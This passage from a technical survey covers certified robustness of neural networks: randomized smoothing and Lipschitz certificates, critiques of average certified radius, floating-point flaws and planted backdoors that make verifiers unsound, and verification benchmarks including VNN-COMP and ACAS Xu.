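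The choice of formula can also change the result. The radius above treats all the other classes as a single rival, so it certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the alternative, which uses the runner-up's share p₂ as well:

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, using both shares gives a radius of 0.19 at σ = 0.25, where the simple formula gives none. Both shares need confidence bounds, and the probability that either bound fails must be at most α.

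### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the image by δ never changes its vector of scores by more than L times the length of δ:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

For a given total change in the scores, the margin shrinks most when the correct class falls and its rival rises by the same amount, L‖δ‖₂/√2 each. The margin therefore satisfies

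$$m(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

and it stays positive for every change shorter than

$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35. The network computes the margin whenever it classifies an image, so the certificate takes one forward pass and one division. One pass over the test set gives the whole curve of certified accuracy against ε. In deployment, where the correct label is unknown, the gap between the two highest scores gives a radius within which the answer can't change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) points out that a confidently wrong answer also gets a certificate.

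It is hard to find a small L that provably holds. The usual method multiplies the layers' constants. An affine layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and ReLU's is 1. In the small network μ from the section on verifiers, the first layer turns x into x + 1 and x, which stretches changes by √2. The output layer subtracts one unit from the other, which can stretch changes by another factor of √2, so the product is 2. The network's output is a margin and equals 1.1 at x = 0, so the certified radius is 1.1/2 = 0.55. The true constant is 1, which would give a radius of 1.1. Both radii are too small, because μ is robust at every budget. A single constant for the whole network doesn't reflect the fact that the margin stops falling once it reaches 0.1.

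The slack multiplies with depth. If 20 layers each contributed a factor of √2, the certified radius would be 1,024 times too small. Lipschitz networks therefore use weight matrices that are orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and multiplying the layers' constants adds no slack.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get such weights. The first adds a penalty to the training loss for weights that aren't orthogonal. The resulting weights are usually only close to orthogonal, so the certificate isn't valid without a bound on how far the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1. The second computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that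 every training step keeps them orthogonal.

Constraining the Lipschitz constant makes a network less flexible. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training such networks, notes that the constraint often prevents them from producing the large margins that certification needs. The constraint also rules out ordinary transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Comparing Lipschitz networks with one another

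Some Lipschitz layers take much longer to train than others, so training them all for the same number of passes through the data gives the slow ones more computing time. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the training time in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. They put seven types of layer into the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimiser, and trained each for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. The study covered four datasets and four network sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters. For each combination, they chose the learning rate and weight decay through 16 random trials on a validation set, rather than tuning on test images, as is common in certified training.

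The measurements included memory and speed as well as accuracy, because the layers differ in how much computation they need in training and at prediction. SOC, which builds an orthogonal layer from a truncated infinite series, applies 5 convolutions in training and 12 at prediction. Cayley and LOT do their extra computation on the weights, so they add little at prediction once the software has stored the result, but the computation they need in training grows with the size of the image. Prach and colleagues chose the settings by certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, so a layer type might have done better at a larger budget with other settings.

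The strongest recent results come from LipNeXt. It uses the third approach, keeping its weights orthogonal throughout training, and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report. BRONet is the strongest earlier network, and AOL is one of the seven types in the controlled comparison. The generated images are extra training data from a diffusion model.

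| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

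Training on generated images raises certified accuracy more than changing the architecture does. The images add 7.7 points to BRONet at 36/255 and 12.0 at 108/255. Replacing BRONet with the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt adds 2.6 and 0.8 points at those budgets without the images, and 0.9 and 0.4 with them. A paper that trained its own network on generated images and compared it with an older one trained without them could report a large gain from the data alone. The ranking also depends on the budget. Among the three networks trained without extra data, AOL has the lowest certified accuracy at 36/255 and the highest at 108/255.

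(These budgets are ℓ2 lengths, although they look like the ℓ∞ budgets of earlier sections. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 contains changes about twelve times as long as 36/255.)

The largest LipNeXt model for ImageNet has two billion parameters. One version reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, only 0.5 percentage points above BRONet, which used generated images and 86 million parameters to reach 40.7%. Another version, trained for larger perturbations, reached 22.4% at radius 1, which is 8.2 points above the earlier Lipschitz result of 14.2%.

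### The three guarantees side by side

The table summarises common practice in each family. The proofs in the first and last columns also assume exact arithmetic, which real computers don't use.

| | Network checked by a verifier | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Object certified | The network | The majority vote | The network |
| Certainty | Proof | Error probability per image, often 0.001 | Proof |
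| Training | Certified training with bounds in the loss | Training on noisy images, in some methods with attacks | Constrained weights; about 18 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 GPUs for the largest LipNeXt |
| Prediction alone | One forward pass | 100 to 10,000 passes | One forward pass |
| Prediction with certificate | Up to 1,000 seconds or more | About 100,000 passes | One forward pass |
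| Test images | All 10,000 on CIFAR-10 in recent work, 100 to 1,000 in many older papers | Usually 1,000 or fewer on ImageNet | Usually the whole test set |
| Extra data or models | Teacher networks in some recent methods | Pretrained denoisers in some of the strongest systems | Generated images in the strongest CIFAR-10 results |

Ranking two certified accuracies together can be misleading even when they share a dataset, norm and radius. On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, Cohen and colleagues report 37% for a smoothed classifier from 2019, and Hu and colleagues report 22.4% for the best Lipschitz network of 2026. A table sorted by certified accuracy would put the smoothed classifier almost 15 points ahead. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because it is about ±4 points for the 500 images Cohen and colleagues used. Smoothing also leads at radius 36/255, because its certified accuracy at any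 radius below 0.5 is at least the 49% it reaches at 0.5.

The ranking does not account for the computation each certificate takes. At σ = 0.5, smoothing needs at least 301 noisy copies of an image, all classified the same way, to certify radius 1 with α = 0.001. With only one forward pass per image, smoothing would certify 0% of images and LipNeXt 22.4%. If two minutes per image and a small chance of error are acceptable, smoothing is the better choice. A useful comparison would give each method the same computing time per image and show how certified accuracy changes as that time increases.

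### Average certified radius

Within smoothing, researchers often compare methods by a single figure, the average certified radius. It is the mean over all test images of the certified radius, with zero for images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it uses the whole curve and doesn't depend on a chosen perturbation budget. It also reflects improvements at larger radii that a test at one small budget would miss. It came into use in 2020, when researchers began to train smoothed classifiers directly for larger radii.

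*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should stop using average certified radius. Its main objection is that an image's radius grows very steeply as p, the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of the image correctly, approaches 1. At σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a misclassified image adds the same amount, but also corrects its classification.

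In an extreme case, a classifier that always returns the first of two equally common classes is right on half the images, with p = 1. A second classifier is right on every image, with p = 0.9. With 100 noisy copies per image, the second has the higher average certified radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909. With 100,000, it reaches about 1.9, while the second can't exceed 1.28 with any number of copies. The ranking therefore depends on the number of copies, and using more makes it worse.

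The same thing happens with real networks. The table gives some of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. Gaussian training only adds noise to the training images, CAT-RS is a more elaborate method from 2023, and "easy-image training" is the method Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the metric.

| Training | σ | Average radius | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
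|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.5 | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy-image | 0.5 | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| Easy-image | 1.0 | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% |

The classifier in the last row has the highest average, but the one above it does better at every radius in the table. The last-row classifier's higher average comes from radii above about 1.9, which no classifier with σ = 0.5 can certify from 100,000 copies.

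Easy-image training drops the images that the base network often gets wrong under noise, more often samples those it classifies confidently, and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. This alone gave the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet it reproduced 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues also reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences. Of the ten that adapted the base network and claimed a state-of-the-art result, seven based the claim on the average without an improvement at every radius.

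Sun and colleagues conclude that the metric led researchers to neglect hard images. That is convincing for clean accuracy, which fell under all the newer methods. But their experiments also suggest that neglecting hard images can bring a real improvement. At σ = 0.25, dropping those images and changing nothing else left clean accuracy almost the same (81.2% instead of 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. A network with limited capacity may do better if it doesn't use that capacity on images it would fail anyway. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real.

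They propose two replacements. When every method uses the same number of noisy copies and the same α, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This compares training methods fairly, but no single classifier achieves the resulting curve. In the table, the best result at radius 0 comes from σ = 0.25 and the best at radius 1.0 from σ = 0.5, so someone choosing a classifier to deploy still needs the separate curves.

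When the number of copies varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, measured with a large sample. At a given noise level, one classifier is better than another at every sampling budget if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, it correctly classifies more images with p above that threshold. If the two distributions cross, neither classifier is better overall.

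If readers still want one number, researchers can repair the average by capping each radius first. In the two-class example with 100,000 copies, a cap of 1 gives the useless classifier an average of 0.5 and the useful one 1.0. The cap should be the largest input change that matters in the application, and researchers should set it before they see any results.

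## Checking that the proofs are valid

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the verifier is sound. Verifiers are programs that run on ordinary computers, so they can report false proofs even when their algorithms are sound in theory.

### How a verifier can report a false proof

Computers store the values in a neural network as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, a common format for networks, has 24 of them, or about seven decimal digits. After every operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. From 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upwards, neighbouring single-precision numbers are at least two apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ changes nothing and the order of a sum affects its result:

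$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0 \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, both sums give 1.

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. If the smallest margin in the ball is 0.0000001, a verifier can correctly prove that it is positive, but the running network may still misclassify an image there. Rounding can also affect the verifier's own arithmetic, so it may compute a lower bound of 0.0000001 when the correct value is −0.0000001. Careful implementations of bound propagation avoid this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

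Mixed-integer and linear programming solvers also work with tolerances. They accept solutions that violate constraints slightly, often by about one part in a million, and stop once they are close enough to the optimum. These tolerances can change the verdict when the smallest margin is near zero. Programming errors are more dangerous because they can produce a false proof even when the network fails by a wide margin.

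### Counterexamples to verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false proofs by MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained a small convolutional network for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10, with certified accuracies of 94.63% at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% at 2/255. For each network, they drew 32 test images at random from those that MIPVerify had proved robust, and put each image through three steps:

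1. Darken the image by multiplying all its pixel values by one factor. Search for a factor at which MIPVerify still proves robustness but no longer does so if the factor is about 10⁻⁷ smaller.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the ball with the smallest margin, which should now be almost zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, keeping those that lower the margin computed by the running network. Repeat up to 1,000 times.

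The final image had to lie inside the ball in both single and double precision, so a misclassification meant that the proof did not hold for the network as it actually ran. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The table gives the number of successes out of 32 images.

| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
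| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of those successes. The first step moves each image to the edge of robustness, so these figures aren't an error rate for ordinary test images. In many of the failed searches, MIPVerify ran out of time before the search had found an image close enough to the boundary, so the failures don't show that the other proofs were valid.

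Loose bounds offer some protection against invalid proofs caused by rounding errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the darkened ones. Its lower bound on the margin is usually well below the true minimum, so if the bound is positive, the true margin is probably much larger than the rounding errors. A complete verifier lacks this protection because it is designed to prove every robust image robust, however small the margin.

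Someone who controls the weights can remove the buffer against rounding errors. Jia and Rinard built a small network with two scores. One is always 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a ReLU unit that, in exact arithmetic, only just stays at zero throughout the perturbation ball. CROWN proved the network robust. When the network ran, however, rounding errors could push the unit's output above 10⁻⁷, and random search found misclassified inputs with all five convolution methods. Multiplying both scores by ten million made them look like those of an ordinary classifier.

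Jia and Rinard argue that verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 is unsafe, because nothing guarantees that this margin covers the effect of rounding errors, especially if an attacker chose the weights. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would be slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic. They find it more promising to restrict the network. If all activations are multiples of one step size, all weights are multiples of another, and the product of the two step sizes is more than twice the largest possible error, then rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error. The binarized networks in the section on threat models are an extreme case of this.

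### The network as deployed

Rounding its bounds outward protects a verifier from its own rounding errors, but the deployed network may still produce a value outside those bounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they cover every output that the deployed network can produce. The deployed network's output depends on the number format, the hardware, the software library and the order of the additions. The order can change from run to run when many processors share the work.

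In double precision, adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gives 512. If the computer adds 2⁵³ first, then the ones, then −2⁵³, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. A verifier that uses the first order computes every intermediate result exactly, so its lower and upper bounds are both 512. These bounds are correct for real numbers but exclude the 0 that the second order produces.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds with outward rounding contain the deployed network's output if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the network. If the order can vary, the verifier must compute its lower bound using the order that gives the lowest result and its upper bound using the order that gives the highest. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

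To test existing verifiers, they hid sums like this one in an MNIST network, so that the result of the sum switched a backdoor on or off. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. One type of backdoor depended on the number format, and three others depended on the order of addition and were increasingly difficult for a verifier. The easiest of the three was active in five of the eight combinations of library, processor and batch size they tried. In PyTorch on a GPU, it was active when the network classified one image at a time and inactive when it classified ten together.

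They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images, since the backdoor could change the answer on all of them.

| Verifiers | Number format | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

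Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder order test to luck, because wider intervals or a different order of addition could have covered the hidden output.

The last column is the weakest evidence, because the hardest backdoor never switched on in any of the eight environments. Missing it counts as a failure only if a verifier should cover every conceivable order, rather than just those that real systems use. The number-format result is stronger evidence, because people often run networks in single precision, and the verifiers that worked in double precision certified a network that was wrong on almost every image in single precision. The attack requires someone to plant values such as 2²⁴ in the weights, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce, so it matters most to a buyer who certifies a network from a supplier they don't trust.

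Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the deployment, for example a fixed order of operations, which it would copy along with the number format and rounding rule. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding error has a known limit.

### Tests with known answers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a proof is much harder when the verifier outputs only a verdict. If one verifier reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, most benchmarks have no independent label to show whether the network is robust.

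Adding images with known adversarial examples is of limited help in exposing unsound verifiers, because verifiers that begin with an attack can refute these instances without using the code that might contain the error. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-100 benchmark that keeps about 18% of such instances for this purpose. SuperSimple's basic PGD attack found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 instances, as many as any other tool.

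Some instances in SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the developers of α,β-CROWN, contain planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these instances, the known counterexample shows that the proof is invalid. The version in the 2026 competition has 60 instances on two networks.

SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, gets its labels from logic. It consists of 100 random logical formulas, 50 of which can be made true, each encoded as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", for example, can become the unit

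$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. One output of the network reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1. The verifier must decide whether any input meets both conditions, and the answer is yes exactly when the formula can be true. This exposes false proofs on half of the instances and false counterexamples on the other half. But the networks contain no convolutions, so an error in the code that bounds convolutional layers would go unnoticed.

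*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to SoundnessBench. Its framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine recipes for building networks that are robust by design. One recipe subtracts two ReLU units that have the same input but different constants, like the network μ in the section on running the verifier. The difference can never be negative, however loose a verifier's bounds are. Another maps the whole ball to a single point before the main part of the network, which can then be arbitrarily large. A third computes the critical radius by mixed-integer programming and sets the budget just below it.

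They ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each.

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly reported as not robust | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances. For instance, several verifiers gave wrong answers when the budget was 0.999 times the critical radius. Mistakes like these make certified accuracy too low, and running the network on the supposed counterexample can expose them.

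All 225 instances are labeled robust, so they can't be used to detect false proofs. A program that always answered "robust" would get a perfect score. The evidence for the labels also varies in strength. For 31 instances, the labels depend on a mixed-integer solver, the kind of software in which Jia and Rinard found false proofs. For another 22, which use polynomial networks, a numerical search from 50 random starting points failed to find the decision boundary inside the ball, which is good evidence of robustness but not a proof.

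Troxell and colleagues found a source of false proofs when they separately tested budgets above the critical radius, where the network is not robust. To prove robustness, a verifier has to rule out every rival class. One popular verifier, which they don't name, kept only the result for the last class it checked. For example, if the network could mistake a 7 for a 3 but not for a 9, and the verifier checked 9 last, it could wrongly report a proof. More precise arithmetic would not have prevented this bug, which affected only a preprocessing step based on mixed-integer programming. The developers have since corrected it.

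Tools can also find some errors without labels. ACT, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the values lie within the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but finding no such value in a sample doesn't prove that the bounds are correct.

### Counterexample checks in VNN-COMP 2026

Under VNN-COMP's 2026 rules, when verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, and a single valid counterexample outweighs any number of claimed proofs. The rules describe no majority vote, although Troxell and colleagues, citing the 2025 report, write that the competition uses one when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances. Troxell and colleagues are right that a false proof earns the same points as a true one if nobody produces a counterexample.

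Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small amount. This could make two contradictory answers both count as correct, because a robust network may have a counterexample just outside the permitted ball. In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on it in a fixed software environment and sorted the results by output:

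- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns points and proves other tools' claims of robustness wrong, which costs each of them 150 points.
- If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property, the counterexample still earns full points, but it doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.
- Otherwise the answer is incorrect.

Suppose the smallest margin in the ball is 0.00005. If one tool proves robustness and another submits the image with that margin as a counterexample, both get full points, although only the first is right. This rule is reasonable for a contest, since rounding may have led the second tool to compute a slightly negative margin. But it would be a poor way to compute empirical robust accuracy, because the network still classifies the submitted image correctly. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference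 run uses floating-point arithmetic, so a borderline counterexample might be judged differently on another system.

Their count of incorrect results on the regular benchmarks needs careful reading, because it includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
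| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. Agate's total is a poor measure of whether its proofs are valid, because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. On a benchmark for aircraft engine parts, it received 17 penalties, exactly the number of instances for which other tools found valid counterexamples. For most of the other tools, the table doesn't show how many of the errors were false proofs.

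A tool can have few results marked incorrect even if its method is unsound. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for extremes, and reports a proof if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound because the true range may be wider. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and marked two of its results incorrect, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks. On that benchmark, SobolBox also got credit for nine proofs, while no other tool had more than eight. It therefore probably earned points for a claimed proof that no sound verifier had confirmed and no attack had refuted.

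### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can save a proof along with its verdict so that a smaller, simpler program can check the proof. For branch and bound, the proof can list the cases and give, for each one, a short calculation showing that a counterexample is impossible.

The split at x = 0 that settled the network μ at ε = 2 gives a proof with two cases. Write a for ReLU(x + 1) and b for ReLU(x), so that a counterexample requires a − b + 0.1 ≤ 0. If x ≤ 0, then b = 0 and a ≥ 0. Adding −a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0 to the counterexample inequality gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. If x ≥ 0, then a = x + 1 and b = x, and substituting them gives 1.1 ≤ 0, which is also impossible. The checker confirms both calculations and checks that the two cases cover the whole ball.

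In larger networks, the verifier multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number before adding them, choosing these multipliers so that the sum is a contradiction. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities of a case have no common solution. The check doesn't depend on the verifier choosing them correctly, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid consequence. If rounding makes them slightly wrong, the checker may reject a proof of a true claim, but it won't accept a proof of a false one if it computes with exact fractions.

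Checking time depends mainly on the number of cases. A proof with a million cases needs a million sets of multipliers, and exact fractions are slow to add, but the checker doesn't have to search for splits or multipliers. Verifiers that aren't based on branch and bound need other kinds of proof. Troxell and colleagues point out, for example, that nnenum computes a set containing all possible outputs, so a checker would have to confirm that set layer by layer.

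Someone who relies on such a proof must still trust the checker and the translation of the network and specification into inequalities. If the inequalities describe exact arithmetic, the proof also doesn't cover the effects of rounding in the deployed network. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require saved proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

### The effect on published accuracies

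One false proof raises certified accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images and by 1 point on a set of 100. In the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 0.12 points above SABR's, so 12 false proofs for MTL-IBP and none for SABR would have produced the whole lead. MTL-IBP's 8.4-point lead over IBP in CTBench is much safer, because about 13% of MTL-IBP's proofs would have to be false to cancel it, even if all of IBP's were true.

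Rounding errors are unlikely to have that effect on networks that nobody has tampered with. The largest computed margin that Jia and Rinard's random search overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the smallest margins of 10,000 test images were spread evenly over a range of one unit, about three would fall between zero and that value. Even if all three proofs were false, certified accuracy would drop by 0.03 percentage points. Programming errors are not limited in this way, because a bug like the one with rival classes can affect images whose margins are far from zero.

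None of the experiments above measures what share of the proofs behind a published certified accuracy are false. Jia and Rinard darkened their images on purpose, Szász and colleagues planted backdoors, and Troxell and colleagues built most of their networks for the test. The competition's counts combine many kinds of network and property, and they omit false proofs that nobody refuted.

Researchers could roughly estimate how many of a network's proofs depend on very small margins by verifying it again, requiring a margin above 0.001 instead of above zero, and counting the proofs lost. A useful second test would be to attack every certified image using the deployed software and hardware.

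## What the figure supports in safety-critical systems

An engineer deciding whether to approve a neural network for an aircraft may receive a certified accuracy as part of the evidence. Before asking what the figure means for safety, the engineer needs to know whether verifiers can handle that kind of network, how often they stop without an answer, and whether anyone besides their developers has tested them.

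Research papers are a poor guide to how verification methods compare. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that dozens of papers on verification appear each year, many with their own benchmarks, and that developers may tune their own method harder than its rivals. The first competition, in 2020, didn't fix the problem, because each team used its own computers, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

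The overall result of a competition can still mislead. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 instances, but only 63% of those on networks from certified training and 62% of those on small vision transformers. The result on the benchmark closest to the engineer's own network is a better guide. Teams may also tune their tools for each benchmark. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, settled 78% of the instances, and someone new to these tools may well settle fewer.

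### Two aviation benchmarks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its industry performance standard, DO-386, dates from December 2020 (cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). The original design looks up its advice in a very large table. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and these became the best-known benchmark in neural network verification.

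Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One of the ten properties concerns an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. Write D for the set of all such encounters. The network must never answer "clear of conflict" (COC) in D:

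$$f(x)_{\mathrm{COC}} > \min_{j \neq \mathrm{COC}} f(x)_j \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

The rule covers a whole region of the input space, including encounters that nobody has recorded, rather than a ball around a test image.

Such a formula is easy to get wrong. Brix and colleagues describe a rule that neither strong turn may count as the worst option when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, and write it as "the lowest score must not belong to a strong turn". That is correct if a low score means bad advice. But ACAS Xu advises the action with the lowest score, so the formula would forbid the strong turns. A verifier would prove or refute the formula either way, with no sign of the error.

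The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 instances in total. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all of them in 2026, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47, under a limit of 116 seconds per instance. When researchers first verified these properties, some instances took days and others never finished.

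The 75% of instances proved is not a certified accuracy, because it isn't measured on a test set with correct labels. It also depends heavily on the choice of properties. Four of the ten properties supply 180 of the 186 instances, and on a new benchmark of monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 instances. Nor is 75% a score out of 100, because each counterexample is a specific encounter in which a network breaks a rule, and someone has to decide whether the network or the rule is wrong.

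Proving all 186 instances wouldn't rule out a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that verification tools of this kind guarantee a controller's output only at a single instant. In flight, the advice changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next input. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines the network with a model of how the aircraft move. In outline, such a method starts with a set of encounters, finds every piece of advice the network could give in that set, moves the aircraft forward under each, and repeats. If none of the resulting sets contains a near mid-air collision, none is possible under the model. The sets are deliberately larger than necessary, so the method can raise false alarms but can't miss a collision that the model permits. The study used notional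 systems, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the aircraft's motion.

The second benchmark comes from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer. Its three convolutional networks read a series of sensor measurements and estimate the remaining useful life of a component such as a bearing. The output is a number, so there are no classes to get right or wrong. The benchmark has three kinds of rule:

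- Robustness: when 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 input values change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay within a set band.
- Monotonicity: when certain inputs shift by 5% to 20%, the estimate may move only in the expected direction. Heavier wear, for instance, shouldn't lengthen the predicted life.
- If-then: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

Seven tools each settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. An eighth, CORA, proved the same 45 but found none of the counterexamples.

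The 73% proved isn't a certified accuracy, because it combines different rules, perturbation sizes and networks, and because a local proof doesn't require the estimate to be correct. A network that always predicts 500 hours passes every robustness test. Unless the monotonicity tests require a strict change, it passes those too, and only the if-then rules could reveal the problem. Certified accuracy is better in this respect because it doesn't count stable wrong answers as successes.

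### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

In *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace used an estimator for mechanical bearings to explore what proofs could contribute to a system's approval. They concluded that formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verifiers, can assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. They recommended no particular method or tool, and said the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs. The choice of example also matters because the estimator serves maintenance on the ground, where people have more time to catch a mistake than a pilot has to question a collision warning.

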